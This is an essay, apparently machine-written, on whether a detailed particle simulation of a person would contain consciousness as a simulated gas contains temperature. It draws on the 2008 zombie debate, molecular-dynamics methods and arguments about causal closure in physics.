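# Consciousness compared with temperature: whether a detailed physical simulation can leave it out and still have it

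## The choice that a perfect simulation of a person seems to force, and a third answer

A program can simulate a gas by tracking the position and velocity of each molecule, without needing a number for the temperature. The gas still has a temperature. Some people think consciousness relates to the particles of a person roughly as temperature does to the molecules of a gas. On their view, a simulation that tracked only the particles would get the person's behaviour right without explicitly representing consciousness, and the consciousness would still be there. Others think the comparison fails, but they disagree about where.

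"Consciousness" here means subjective experience. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes a lemon. A microphysical simulation is a computation that tracks only a system's basic physical constituents and the laws that govern them. Nobody can run one for a whole human being, but it serves as a thought experiment about how much about a person the physics alone determines.

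### The exchange of 2008

In *Zombies! Zombies?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued against the view that one could take consciousness out of the world and leave every atom moving as before. His main reason was that people talk about consciousness, apparently because they have it. Stephen, a reader who commented on the essay, thought there was an argument for the other side that nobody had yet raised, though he did not commit himself to it.

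Stephen argued that nobody understands consciousness, and that if something nobody understands affects what people do, then nobody should be able to predict what people do. So either (a) consciousness has no effect on behaviour, or (b) a completely detailed simulation of a person, based on the physics we now know, would fail to behave like the person. He found both at least somewhat surprising. He added that anyone who thinks physics is finished and deterministic will find (b) impossible and so accept (a), and he guessed that this is how (a) first became popular, in the nineteenth century.

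A commenter whom Stephen addresses as Nick offered a third answer, (c), that the simulation would behave like the person and would have "consciousness", "which actually refers to some complex physical property". Nick wrote little else in the comment and gave no argument for this answer.

In his reply, Stephen took Nick to mean that consciousness is like temperature or pressure, a property that physical systems have but that nobody needs to know about to simulate them in full detail. He had been counting this as a case of (a), because such a property describes a physical system but does not affect it. Now he saw a difference. We understand temperature, so we can see that a world exactly like ours but without temperature makes no sense (he thought the same of five things that lacked "fiveness"). Perhaps, if we understood consciousness equally well, we would see that a world exactly like ours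 but without consciousness makes no sense either.

The choice between (a) and (b) looks complete because "leaving something out" is ambiguous. A program can leave out temperature by not storing it as a variable used to compute the next state, or by failing to reproduce what temperature does in the gas. The first does not imply the second. If temperature is a feature of how the molecules move, a program that gets the molecules right also gets temperature right, along with everything that depends on it. Someone who had never heard of temperature could run the program and predict the gas's behavior. Stephen's argument works only if the simulation omits consciousness in the second sense, and the fact that nobody understands consciousness does not show that it would.

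Temperature and pressure are macroscopic properties, which belong to a whole system and not to any single part. The system's many parts jointly determine them. In *What Is Consciousness?*, the physicist Wolfram (2021) writes that the molecules of a gas bounce around in a hopelessly complicated way, yet a few macroscopic properties usefully describe what the gas does on a large scale.

### What the three answers assume

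Answer (b) could be true in two ways, only one of which violates causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If closure holds, physical causes suffice for each movement of a person's lips, with no need for a nonphysical cause. Stephen's (b) is compatible with this because it concerns only physics as we now know it, which may be incomplete. Physicists might have missed some law that matters in brains, in which case a simulation that included that law would fix the problem. Or closure might fail, as it does on Descartes's view, where an immaterial soul acts on the body. Then no simulation of the matter alone would keep matching a real person's behavior, however good the physics.

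Answer (a) is epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events produce consciousness but consciousness has no effect on them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, epiphenomenalists hold that the neural process behind a pain makes us wince, and that the pain itself does nothing, even though it seems to cause the wince. Thomas Huxley, who held the view in 1874, compared mental events to a steam whistle that contributes nothing to a locomotive's work (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epiphenomenalism*, 1999). The date fits Stephen's guess about the nineteenth century, though a single date is weak evidence.

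Huxley's whistle also shows why Stephen needed a second sense of "epiphenomenalist". An engineer can unscrew the whistle and the train still runs. Likewise, the epiphenomenalist's experiences "could be stripped off without disturbing the physical world" (*Zapping the Zombies*). But nobody can remove a gas's temperature and leave its molecules moving as they did. When Stephen says that one can be an epiphenomenalist "in this sense", he means that consciousness is not an extra force, because it is not an extra thing. This is a much weaker claim than Huxley's. It is harder to say whether such a property can cause anything than whether the whistle can.

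The relation between temperature and molecules is called supervenience, which means that no two gases can differ in temperature without some difference in their molecules. Another commenter in the same thread, mtraven, had already given a simpler example. Pencils, sticks or iron bars can all make a square. A quantum-level simulation of the universe would not indicate when squares appeared, but it would be absurd to speak of a "zombie-square" that had the physical arrangement of a square without being one. Someone objected that this was too easy, because anybody who knows the locations of the atoms can work out that the object is square. If consciousness were an ordinary higher-level property like that, there would be no "hard problem", which is the problem of why physical processes come with experience at all. This is a serious objection, which accepts the points about squares and temperature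 but challenges the assumption that consciousness is the same kind of property.

In this literature, a zombie is an imagined exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. Zombies behave just as we do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) notes that some of them spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, but philosophers dispute whether they are possible. If they are, then the physical facts do not determine all the facts, and physicalism (the view that everything is physical or wholly determined by the physical) is false. Philosophy Now's *The Zombie Threat to a Science of Mind* reports that philosophers broadly agree on that inference. A program that acted like a person and felt nothing would not be a zombie, because it would not be a physical duplicate of anyone.

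Yudkowsky treated epiphenomenalism and the possibility of zombies as a single doctrine. David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, objected in the thread. He wrote that he accepts that zombies are possible but does not endorse epiphenomenalism, since the argument leaves other views open, including one on which consciousness does act on the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that each claim implies the other. Stephen had already separated them in the opposite way, by allowing that consciousness might have no effects of its own while zombies remained impossible. He seems to be right in his weak sense of "epiphenomenalism", because a description that necessarily fits a physical system must also fit an exact physical copy of it.

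### The premises of answer (c)

Nick's sentence and Stephen's comparison commit anyone who accepts them to a good deal. Spelled out, the position comes to eight premises:

1. A microphysical simulation of a person needs no explicit variable for consciousness, just as a simulation of a gas needs none for temperature.
2. Such a simulation, running on the known laws of physics, would behave as the person behaves, down to what the person says about being conscious.
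3. Consciousness can affect behaviour even though the program never uses it to compute anything.
4. The microphysical facts fix whether there is consciousness, so no exact physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack it.
5. The word "consciousness" refers to some complex physical property, and that property is experience itself, not something that merely goes along with experience.
6. A system has this property or lacks it regardless of what anyone knows about the system or how anyone chooses to describe it.
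7. Someone with the full record of the simulation could in principle work out from it that the person was conscious, as one can work out a temperature from the motions of molecules.
8. The computer that runs the simulation has the property itself, and does not just represent something that has it.

Nick made the points about behaviour and the reference of the word, and claimed that the simulation has consciousness. In his gloss, Stephen added the point about the missing variable and the claim that a duplicate without experience is impossible. Neither stated the premise about causes, and Stephen's first instinct was to deny it, but answer (c) needs it. If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, (c) is a version of (a), and the choice Stephen posed remains.

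The comparison with temperature brings in the premises about description and about the record. One could drop them and keep the rest, but the comparison would then be looser, because we know how to find temperature but might never find consciousness, even with all the data.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the word "consciousness" refers to a physical property. The day after his essay, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Zombie Responses* that, given what "consciousness" actually refers to, it is logically impossible to eliminate consciousness without moving any atoms. That follows if the word refers to something that the arrangement of atoms fixes, so all the doubt is about what the word refers to. Nick gave no reason for his view of this, except implicitly that it offers a way out of Stephen's choice. Yudkowsky argued for his view from the apparent role of awareness in what people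 say, but conceded that nobody yet understands how consciousness happens within physics.

### Where the consciousness would be

Suppose a program simulates a woman called Anna, particle by particle, and its code contains no reference to consciousness. Someone who says that consciousness is "still present" may mean any of three things.

The mildest claim is that Anna, a flesh-and-blood person, is conscious even if a description of her fails to mention it. An epiphenomenalist could agree, and so could Descartes, because the claim is only about what a description leaves out. But if Anna is invented and the program describes nobody, the claim has to be that anyone who fitted the description exactly would be conscious. This is a stronger claim because it is about physical duplicates.

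Answer (c) requires that any exact physical duplicate of Anna be conscious under every possible set of natural laws. Property dualists such as Chalmers deny this. They hold that matter has properties beyond the physical ones, and that natural laws tie those properties to particular arrangements of matter. On this view, a copy of Anna built in our world would be conscious because our laws would give it experience. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who defended epiphenomenalism in the thread, stressed that there is nothing miraculous about experience and brain lining up, since a law of nature guarantees it. But if consciousness is like temperature, Anna's duplicate needs no additional law to be conscious, just as a gas needs none to have a temperature once its molecules are moving. So one can hold that Anna is conscious, and that every copy anyone ever makes of her will be, and still reject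 the claim about duplicates that (c) requires.

The boldest claim is that the computer is conscious. Supervenience does not support this, because it guarantees only that physically alike things are alike in consciousness, and the computer is a rack of chips in which patterns of charge represent Anna's particles. To conclude that the computer is conscious because Anna's physical duplicate is, one needs a further assumption, for instance that consciousness is an organisational invariant, meaning that any system has it if its parts have the right pattern of causal relations, whatever they are made of. One also has to assume that the computer has that pattern and does not merely encode it.

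Some people accept the claim about duplicates but don't extend it to simulations. One was a commenter in the 2008 thread whom others call Mitchell. He favoured a view on which mental properties can't be removed without changing the causal relations, which rules out zombies in the strict sense. Yet he thought that a simulation might match a person's problem-solving abilities and have no experience, if consciousness depends on "substance" rather than "algorithm". The neuroscientist Anil Seth reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Beren (2025), in *Thoughts On AI Consciousness*, reports Seth's argument that awareness depends on our living nature and that computation alone does not imply it, so a simulation of a human mind on existing hardware might well not be conscious.

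The bold claim does not imply the claim about duplicates, either. Someone might think that the laws of our world attach experience to patterns of causation in any material. That person would expect the rack to be conscious but could still think zombies are possible under other laws.

Nick's sentence, read literally, makes the bold claim that the simulation would *have* consciousness. Stephen meant his comparison with temperature as a friendly gloss, but it fits the sentence badly, because a computer that simulates a gas at a thousand degrees does not reach a thousand degrees. Anyone who wants to keep both the sentence and the gloss has to explain why consciousness would carry over into the machine when temperature does not.

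## How a simulated gas has a temperature that the program never mentions

Stephen assumes in the comparison that a program can simulate a gas without a number for its temperature. This is easy to check, because physicists have run such simulations for more than sixty years, using a method called molecular dynamics. The program treats each atom as a point with a position and a velocity, calculates the forces between the atoms, and moves the atoms accordingly.

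### What the program does at each step

GROMACS's *Molecular Dynamics*, a chapter in the manual of a simulation program that many chemists use, divides a run into four steps:

1. Read in the position and velocity of every atom, along with a rule for how the atoms' potential energy depends on their positions.
2. Compute the force on each atom from the positions of the others.
3. Apply Newton's second law for a very short time (about two femtoseconds, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, is common) to get new velocities and positions.
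4. If the user wants output, write down the positions, velocities, energies, temperature, pressure and so on.

The program then goes back to the second step and carries on for as long as the user likes. In GROMACS's default method, called leap-frog, the third step consists of two lines of arithmetic for each atom:

v(t + ½Δt) = v(t − ½Δt) + (Δt / m) F(t)

r(t + Δt) = r(t) + Δt · v(t + ½Δt)

Here r is the atom's position, v its velocity, m its mass, F the force on it and Δt the time step. The force depends only on the atoms' positions. Temperature doesn't appear until the output step, and deleting that step wouldn't change any atom's path.

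GROMACS has a second method, velocity Verlet, which moves the atoms along exactly the same paths as leap-frog if both start from matching points. But the two methods calculate kinetic energy slightly differently, because one averages an atom's velocities before and after a step and then squares the result, while the other squares first and then averages. Two runs can therefore agree on where every atom goes and still print different temperatures. According to the manual, at constant energy the choice of method affects how one interprets the temperature but does not affect the trajectories.

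A real program can still use temperature when setting up the simulation. If the user has no starting velocities, GROMACS draws them at random from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the spread of velocities in a gas at a given temperature. The user has to choose that temperature, but nothing keeps the atoms at it afterwards. If they start on a regular lattice, about half of their kinetic energy soon turns into potential energy as they knock each other out of place, and the temperature falls to roughly half of what the user chose.

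A program can also use temperature in a shortcut. To save time, GROMACS ignores pairs of atoms that are too far apart to affect each other, and it updates its list of nearby pairs only every so often. The risk that an ignored pair drifts into range between updates depends on how fast the atoms move, so GROMACS can use the temperature to choose a safety margin. A slower program that checked every pair at every step wouldn't need the margin.

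### Getting the temperature out

To find the temperature, one adds up the kinetic energy of all the atoms, ½mv² for each, and calls the total K. Then, for N atoms,

T = 2K / ((3N − 3) k_B)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which converts between energy and temperature. Each atom can move in three directions, hence the 3N, and in a system that has settled down each independent direction of motion carries an average energy of ½k_B T.

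We subtract 3 because the motion of the gas as a whole doesn't contribute to its temperature. A canister of gas on a moving train is no hotter than one on the platform. Programs usually set the overall motion to zero, which leaves 3N − 3 independent directions of motion.

*compute temp command*, a manual page for another simulation program called LAMMPS, gives the same formula. LAMMPS calculates temperature separately, in a "compute" that it creates automatically at startup. Other commands can use the result if the user sets them to. So the program does produce a number for temperature, but in a run at constant energy the number only goes to the printout.

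Pressure works in the same way. In a box of volume V,

P = (2K + Σ r_ij · F_ij) / 3V

where the sum runs over all pairs of atoms, r_ij is the displacement from atom j to atom i, and F_ij is the force that j exerts on i. Physicists call the part of the formula that comes from the forces the virial. Pairs that push each other apart raise the pressure and pairs that attract each other lower it. If the atoms exert no forces at all, only the kinetic part remains, and the formula reduces to the familiar gas law. People often think of pressure as molecules hitting a wall, but many simulations have no walls: an atom that leaves the box on the right comes back in on the left. There is still a pressure, and one can still calculate it from positions, velocities and forces.

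### 864 argon atoms

In *Correlations in the Motion of Atoms in Liquid Argon*, the physicist Aneesur Rahman (1964) simulated 864 argon atoms on a CDC 3600 computer. The atoms attracted each other at a distance and repelled each other close up. The simulated argon was a liquid, with a density of 1.374 grams per cubic centimetre and a temperature of 94.4 kelvin (about −179 °C), but the method and the formula are the same for a gas.

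With 864 atoms, 3N − 3 is 2,589. At 94.4 K the total kinetic energy is therefore

K = ½ × 2,589 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 94.4 ≈ 1.69 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

An argon atom has a mass of about 6.63 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so at 94.4 K the root-mean-square speed (the square root of the average squared speed) is about 243 metres a second. Conversely, anyone with the formula can calculate the temperature, 94.4 K, from just a list of 864 velocities with that root-mean-square speed and no overall drift.

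The simulated liquid also behaved much like real argon. The arrangement of atoms around one another agreed well with experiment, and their diffusion rate was 15% lower than the measured value. The approximate forces and tiny sample may account for the difference. Adding a temperature variable would not have removed it, because the atoms' velocities already contained all the information that variable could have provided.

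The temperature calculated at each step of a run like this fluctuates. The total energy stays the same, but the atoms constantly exchange kinetic energy for potential energy. When many of them are moving against each other's repulsion, their kinetic energy K is a little low, and it recovers a moment later. If 864 atoms were in contact with a much larger body at the same temperature, the typical fluctuation would be √(2/2,589), or 2.8%, which is about 2.6 kelvin here. At fixed energy the fluctuation is smaller, because the atoms can exchange kinetic energy only with their own potential energy. For 10²⁰ atoms in contact with the same large body, it would be about one part in ten billion, too small for an ordinary thermometer to detect. Some physicists would call only the average "temperature" and treat the momentary values as estimates of it.

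This formula gives no temperature for a single atom, because with N = 1 both 3N − 3 and K are zero. K is zero because it excludes the motion of the sample as a whole, and here the atom is the whole sample. Converting an atom's kinetic energy directly into kelvins would put an argon atom moving at 100 metres a second at 16 K and one moving at 400 metres a second at 256 K, though both might be neighbours in the same liquid at 94.4 K. Averaged over a long time, the kinetic energy of one atom in the liquid does give 94.4 K, but only because the atom keeps exchanging energy with the other 863. The calculated temperature fluctuates less as the number of atoms grows, but there is no particular number at which temperature begins.

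### Temperature and entropy

The kinetic formula is a way of finding the temperature of classical particles. It isn't the general definition, which also has to cover things like radiation and magnetic spins. The general definition uses entropy, S, which measures (on a logarithmic scale) how many microscopic states a system could be in, given its energy E:

1/T = dS/dE

One over the temperature is dS/dE, the entropy a system gains per unit of energy added. To see why this defines temperature, suppose two bodies touch and a little energy passes from the first to the second. The first loses some entropy and the second gains some. If the second gains more than the first loses, the pair has more possible states than before, so random motion overwhelmingly tends to carry energy in that direction. The flow stops when dS/dE is the same for both bodies, which means their temperatures are equal.

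For a simple gas whose atoms hardly interact, the number of states grows roughly as E^(3N/2). This makes S equal to (3N/2) k_B ln E plus a constant, so dS/dE is 3N k_B / (2E). Solving for the temperature gives T = 2E / (3N k_B). All the energy of such a gas is kinetic, so this matches the earlier formula except that it lacks the −3, which makes no noticeable difference in a large gas.

This definition seems to pose a problem for the comparison. Entropy depends on all the states the gas could be in at a given energy, but a simulation passes through them one at a time and visits hardly any. If temperature depends on what could have happened, it's not obvious that a single run contains it.

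In *A Dynamical Approach to Temperature*, Rugh (1997) proved that it does under certain conditions. Each possible combination of the atoms' positions and momenta can be represented as a point in a space, which for Rahman's atoms has 5,184 dimensions, six for each atom. All the states with the same total energy form a surface in this space, and a run at constant energy traces a path along that surface. The entropy S at energy E is the logarithm of the surface's weighted area, so dS/dE is the fractional rate at which that area grows with energy.

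Rugh's trick was to calculate this growth one patch at a time. Take a small patch of the surface and move each of its points at right angles to the surface, just far enough to raise the energy by a fixed small amount. The patch will stretch or shrink a little as it moves. The rate at which it does so is

Φ = ∇ · (∇H / |∇H|²)

where H is the total energy as a function of the state. One can calculate Φ from the state that the system is in at that moment. Its average over the whole surface is exactly 1/T, in units where k_B is 1.

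The last step is to replace the average of Φ over the surface with its average along a single trajectory. *Time averages* (2022), a set of teaching slides from the Thomas Young Centre, explains the ergodic hypothesis as the idea that a trajectory, given long enough, will visit each point of the surface equally often. If this holds, the two averages are equal. So for almost every starting state, one can get the thermodynamic temperature by following one trajectory and averaging Φ along it, without counting any states that the system didn't visit.

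Rugh illustrated the formula with N identical oscillators, which are like weights on springs. For these, Φ equals (N − 1)/E at every point of the surface, so the temperature is E/(N − 1). He admitted that this system isn't ergodic and doesn't strictly meet the conditions of his theorem. The formula gives no finite temperature for a single oscillator, much as the kinetic formula gives none for a single atom.

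He concluded that temperature is intrinsic to a system's dynamics in a way that entropy is not. This helps the comparison, because the motion of the particles then contains the thermodynamic temperature as well as the kinetic one. But the theorem assumes ergodicity and concerns an average over unlimited time. *Dynamical Temperature from the Phase Space Trajectory* (2017) warns that a finite stretch of trajectory doesn't cover the surface and holds only minimal information about the temperature.

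For large systems, though, having many atoms seems to matter more in practice than following them for a long time. With many atoms, nearly every state on the surface has close to the average kinetic energy, so a short path will give about the right temperature unless it starts somewhere very peculiar. Rahman studied motions that lasted around 10⁻¹¹ seconds, in which his atoms could have explored only a minute fraction of the surface, yet he gave their temperature to three figures.

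### When the temperature does steer the atoms

Chemists often want to simulate something at a fixed temperature, like a flask in a water bath, so they add a thermostat to the program. *Velocity rescaling*, from the manual for NAMD, a third simulation program, describes one of the simplest kinds. Every so often the program multiplies all the velocities by √(T₀/T), where T₀ is the temperature the user wants and T is the one the program has calculated, and then uses the new velocities to move the atoms. If Rahman's atoms had drifted up to 97 K, returning them to 94.4 K would have meant slowing every atom by about 1.3%.

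Other thermostats are gentler. The one named after Shuichi Nosé and William Hoover adds a friction term to Newton's law:

acceleration = F/m − (p/Q) v

rate of change of p = T − T₀

Here p is an extra variable that stands for the surroundings, and Q sets how strongly they act on the atoms. When the gas is too hot, p rises. Positive friction takes energy out and negative friction puts energy in, as the Thomas Young Centre notes. Temperature is now an explicit variable in the full sense, because the program uses it to work out where the atoms go next. The choice between the two ways of calculating kinetic energy, which changed only the printout before, now changes the atoms' paths, according to GROMACS.

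The program needs a thermostat because it leaves out the water bath. Another method, the Andersen thermostat, occasionally picks atoms and gives them new random velocities, as though molecules from outside had struck them. If the program tracked those outside molecules too, it wouldn't need the thermostat. So temperature has to go in as a variable when a simulation doesn't track all the particles that matter. A full microphysical simulation of a person would include the air in the room, so it could do without that variable.

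Including a temperature variable in the program doesn't guarantee that the simulated gas has that temperature, either. Some thermostats that rescale velocities have a fault called the "flying ice cube". Over a long run, the rescaling moves energy from the molecules' vibrations into the motion of the whole sample, which ends up as a rigid lump moving through space. If the program doesn't subtract that overall motion, it keeps reporting the temperature the user asked for, even though the molecules have almost stopped moving relative to one another.

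### Three senses of "not modelled explicitly"

Someone who says that a simulation doesn't model temperature explicitly might mean that the program has no variable for it, that it doesn't appear in the program's laws, or that the programmer didn't know about it. One of these can be true while another is false, and answer (c) doesn't require all three to be true.

Whether a program has a variable for temperature depends partly on how it stores its data. One could rewrite Rahman's program to store the total kinetic energy K and each atom's velocity divided by √K, then multiply by √K at every step to recover the real velocities. K is just the temperature in other units, so the program would now use a temperature to compute the next state, but every atom would move exactly as before. Answer (c) therefore requires only that a program could do without a variable for consciousness, even if some programs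 contain one.

Whether a program can leave out temperature depends on the laws it simulates. Newton's law and the forces between argon atoms have no separate term for temperature, so a program can leave it out and still get the atoms' paths right. Answer (c) needs consciousness to be "not modelled" in this sense. If the attraction between two atoms instead grew weaker in a hot gas, in a way that the atoms' positions and velocities could not account for, a program without a temperature term would get the paths wrong. Similarly, if the laws governing a person's particles contained a term for consciousness that nobody could replace with a physical one, a simulation that left it out would diverge from the person's behaviour, which is Stephen's answer (b).

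Rahman knew what temperature was, but that knowledge made no difference to the two lines of arithmetic. A simulation can also produce things its programmer never thought of. In a doctoral thesis, Fehder (1970) studied how particles moved in a dense model fluid and found that the empty space gathered into large, irregular and "surprisingly persistent" holes. Particles mostly travelled in groups, and mostly near a hole. Such holes can form without any line of the program referring to them.

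Ignorance of this kind doesn't interfere with prediction, as Stephen's original argument supposed. Fehder's holes affected how the particles diffused, but one could have predicted the diffusion by running the program without noticing a hole. Ignorance of a law would spoil the prediction. A programmer who didn't know that argon atoms attract each other would never get a liquid, however well he understood temperature. If somebody came to understand consciousness completely, they could run the same particle simulation as everyone else, and answer (c) would be as true or false as before.

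## Whether known physics would reproduce a person's behaviour

Rahman's program worked because he had a good approximation to the forces between argon atoms. A program for a person would need the right laws for everything in the person's brain. Answers (a) and (c) assume that physicists already have those laws, but according to answer (b) they do not.

### The Core Theory

The physicist Sean Carroll defends the assumption in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. He relies on what Wilczek (2015), in *Physics in 100 Years*, calls the Core Theory, which is the Standard Model of particle physics plus Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is weak (anywhere not near a black hole). The theory leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, but it covers electrons, atomic nuclei and the electromagnetic forces between them, which are nearly all there is to a brain at this level.

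Carroll thinks we can tell in advance where the Core Theory will work, unlike older theories, though he doesn't think physics is almost finished. Newton's law of gravity fits the planets well, but we can't tell from the law itself whether it will fail for strong gravity, very weak gravity or fast objects. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which applies to any interaction in which the particles exchange less than a certain amount of energy. Unknown physics at higher energies can affect such interactions only through a few constants, which physicists have measured, and through corrections that shrink as the energy falls.

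Experiments have confirmed the theory up to about 10¹¹ electron volts per interaction. The bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electron volts, and the chemical reactions in living things stay below 100 electron volts. Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of a billion for the energies in a brain to fall outside it.

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that no undiscovered particle or force could matter to a brain. By a principle called crossing symmetry, any particle that can affect an electron can also be produced by colliding an electron with its antiparticle. Extra particles of this kind would give the Z boson, a heavy and short-lived particle, more ways to decay. Physicists at CERN measured its decay and expressed the result as a number of kinds of neutrino. They got 2.9840 ± 0.0082,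 and there are three known kinds. This rules out an unknown particle that has less than half the Z's mass and interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even an interaction that strong would be far too weak to affect a brain, since about 10²¹ neutrinos pass through a person in a lifetime and roughly one of them hits anything.

Heavier particles could have escaped this search, but they must be rare, or astronomers would have noticed their mass. If each had a mass of 10¹¹ electron volts, a litre of space could contain about three of them, and a brain about four. A new force would have to be weaker than gravity at distances beyond a tenth of a millimetre, and at most a millionth as strong as electromagnetism at the width of an atom.

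### What a new law would have to look like

Someone who thinks consciousness changes what particles do can still propose a new law. Carroll asks them to write it down. One option is to change the odds in quantum mechanics, where the probability of an outcome a is

p(a) = |ψ_a|²

and ψ_a is the number that the quantum state assigns to that outcome. The new rule would be p(a) = f(ψ_a, M_a), where M_a stands for something mental. Another option is to let the mass and charge of an electron depend on the situation it is in, including the mental situation. Either change could speed up or slow down chemical reactions in a brain, and so affect what a person says. But its proponent would have to explain what the mental quantity is and how it changes over time, and where the energy comes from when an electron gets heavier.

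A law that took effect only in brains would also violate locality. In the Core Theory, an electron responds only to the fields at its own location, so it obeys the same equations in a rock as in a head. Under the new law, it would have to respond to the arrangement of a vast number of distant particles. The density of particles in a brain also gives no reason to expect the theory to fail there, because, as Carroll points out, a brain is practically empty space by the standards of particle physics.

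All the precise evidence comes from a few particles at a time, which is the argument's weak point. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, writes that reading Carroll helped him realise that we have virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Carroll concedes that existing data don't necessarily rule out laws that take effect only in complicated collections of particles. He also says that his argument assumes the world is entirely physical, which a dualist will not grant. He therefore shows how much well-tested physics a dualist would have to amend, without refuting dualism. That should count heavily in favour of the premise for anyone without an independent reason to expect an exception in brains.

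### Causal closure

An older and more general case for causal closure doesn't depend on the details of the Core Theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists' views about what can have physical effects have changed several times. The mechanistic physics of the seventeenth century allowed very few kinds of cause. Early Newtonian physics put no real limit on them, so it was respectable to propose a special mental force. The mid-nineteenth-century discovery that energy is conserved narrowed the range again, and twentieth-century physiology arguably narrowed it further. According to the blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, the philosopher David Papineau holds that the evidence for closure became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century.

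The philosopher of physics J. Brian Pitts thinks it is circular to argue from the conservation of energy that no nonphysical mind acts on the brain (Closer To Truth's *Pitts's Interactionist Dualism* gives a summary). The argument, which people often treat as decisive, is that if a nonphysical mind moved an atom, the atom would gain energy from nowhere. But energy is conserved where the laws stay the same over time, and a nonphysical mind that acted on the brain would break this symmetry there. Physics would then give no reason to expect conservation in the brain, so to insist on it is to assume that no such mind acts there. *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism* (White 2017) also denies that the conservation laws make it unscientific to reject closure, in reply to the exclusion argument, which uses closure to conclude that mental causes must be physical.

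These replies seem right, but they don't affect the simpler argument that people have studied nerves and muscles for a long time and have never needed a nonphysical cause to explain how they work. This is evidence, not proof, and its strength depends on how closely anyone has looked.

### When the simulation and the person part ways

Suppose a program starts with an exact copy of Anna's state, except that one atom is out of place by 10⁻²⁰ metres. In a liquid such errors grow exponentially, because each collision magnifies them. If the error doubles every 10⁻¹² seconds, roughly as in a simple liquid, it reaches the width of an atom after 33 doublings. Within a fraction of a billionth of a second, the simulated molecules are no longer where Anna's are.

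Two runs of Rahman's program would diverge in the same way, but both would still give liquid argon at about 94.4 K. Much of a person's behaviour is similarly stable. Anna will go on speaking her own language and recognising her mother. But chance affects whether a nerve cell releases its chemical signal, and some decisions are close, so Anna may order tea while the simulated Anna orders coffee. On the usual interpretation, quantum mechanics adds chance of its own, so even a perfect copy of her state would not guarantee the same choice.

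It is therefore unreasonable to require the simulation to do the same thing as Anna at the same second. The premise should be that it does things Anna might have done, each as often as she would if the same situation could be repeated many times. A consistent difference in those frequencies would refute the premise, but a single mismatch over a cup of coffee would not.

Stephen said that people who believe physics is finished and deterministic will find (b) impossible. On this reading, they don't need to believe in determinism to reach that conclusion, only that known physics gets the probabilities right. Closure can also allow for chance. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* formulates it so that physical causes need not determine their effects.

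### Consciousness as a further cause

Interactionist dualists believe that consciousness isn't physical and that it affects the body. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, doesn't endorse the view but thinks philosophers dismiss it too quickly. In the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, a system can be in a combination of states, called a superposition, until a measurement "collapses" it into one of them. Physicists don't agree on what counts as a measurement, though everyone agrees that observation by a conscious person does. Chalmers suggests that conscious states might be unable to exist in superposition. If so, when a superposition in the brain would otherwise produce two experiences at once, one would be selected, and the brain would settle into the matching physical state.

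He admits that other interpretations of quantum mechanics give consciousness no such role. He also notes that consciousness would apparently have to select outcomes nonrandomly to make an interesting difference to behaviour, and this would violate the probabilities of quantum mechanics. A defender could accept the violation or settle for consciousness selecting outcomes randomly.

If consciousness selects at random, with the usual odds, a programmer could replace it with a random number generator and Anna's simulation would order tea as often as she does. Consciousness would have a role in the physical world, but (b) would still be false, apart from tiny differences in when collapses happen, which Chalmers says nobody can yet measure. For interactionism to support (b), consciousness has to change the odds. *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws* openly accepts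 a departure from physical law. On its account, the conscious self modifies the electromagnetic interactions between particles, and appealing to quantum chance does not avoid such a departure.

Another route to (b) is strong emergence, the idea that a whole brain has powers that nobody could predict from its parts. In *Putting Consciousness First*, Philip Goff describes a superintelligence that knows the state of every particle in his brain and uses only the Core Theory to predict what comes next. If strong emergence is true, some of its predictions about the particles will be wrong. Goff says this wouldn't require changing the Core Theory, because the brain's powers would add to those of the particles. But a program that contains only the Core Theory would still make the same errors.

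Goff considers the question open because we know so little about how cells carry out the brain's functions. He notes that each pixel of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. He also mentioned that scientists had not finished mapping the connections in a maggot's brain. They have since finished, and in 2024 they published a map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. But a map of connections can't show whether ordinary chemistry accounts for everything the neurons do, so his main point still holds.

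In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Kent (2026) gives a probability of 0.2 to new laws of motion connected with consciousness, partly because he finds it hard to see why evolution would have shaped experience so well if experience did nothing. He concedes that physics describes living creatures very well and that nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly, so any effect must be very subtle. His suggested ways to look for one include experiments on living organisms, searches for strange outputs from quantum computers, and tests of quantum entanglement in which two distant people observe the results directly. These are mostly proposals, and for now the absence of anomalies favours the premise that known physics would reproduce a person's behaviour.

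### Penrose and Hameroff

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff look for the missing ingredient in physics itself. They propose that superpositions form in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and collapse when the difference in gravity between the superposed states becomes large enough. They think these collapses produce moments of consciousness.

Penrose adds that the collapses follow a rule no computer can carry out, which makes his version of (b) unusually strong. If he is right, no program could include the missing law, even once it was discovered, although the cause is physical. Carroll observes that the proposal still treats first-person experience the same way as any other physical account does.

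The evidence against Penrose and Hameroff's proposal is substantial, though incomplete. The proposal requires superpositions in the brain to last many milliseconds. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that they would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, because the brain is warm and wet. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated a much longer time.

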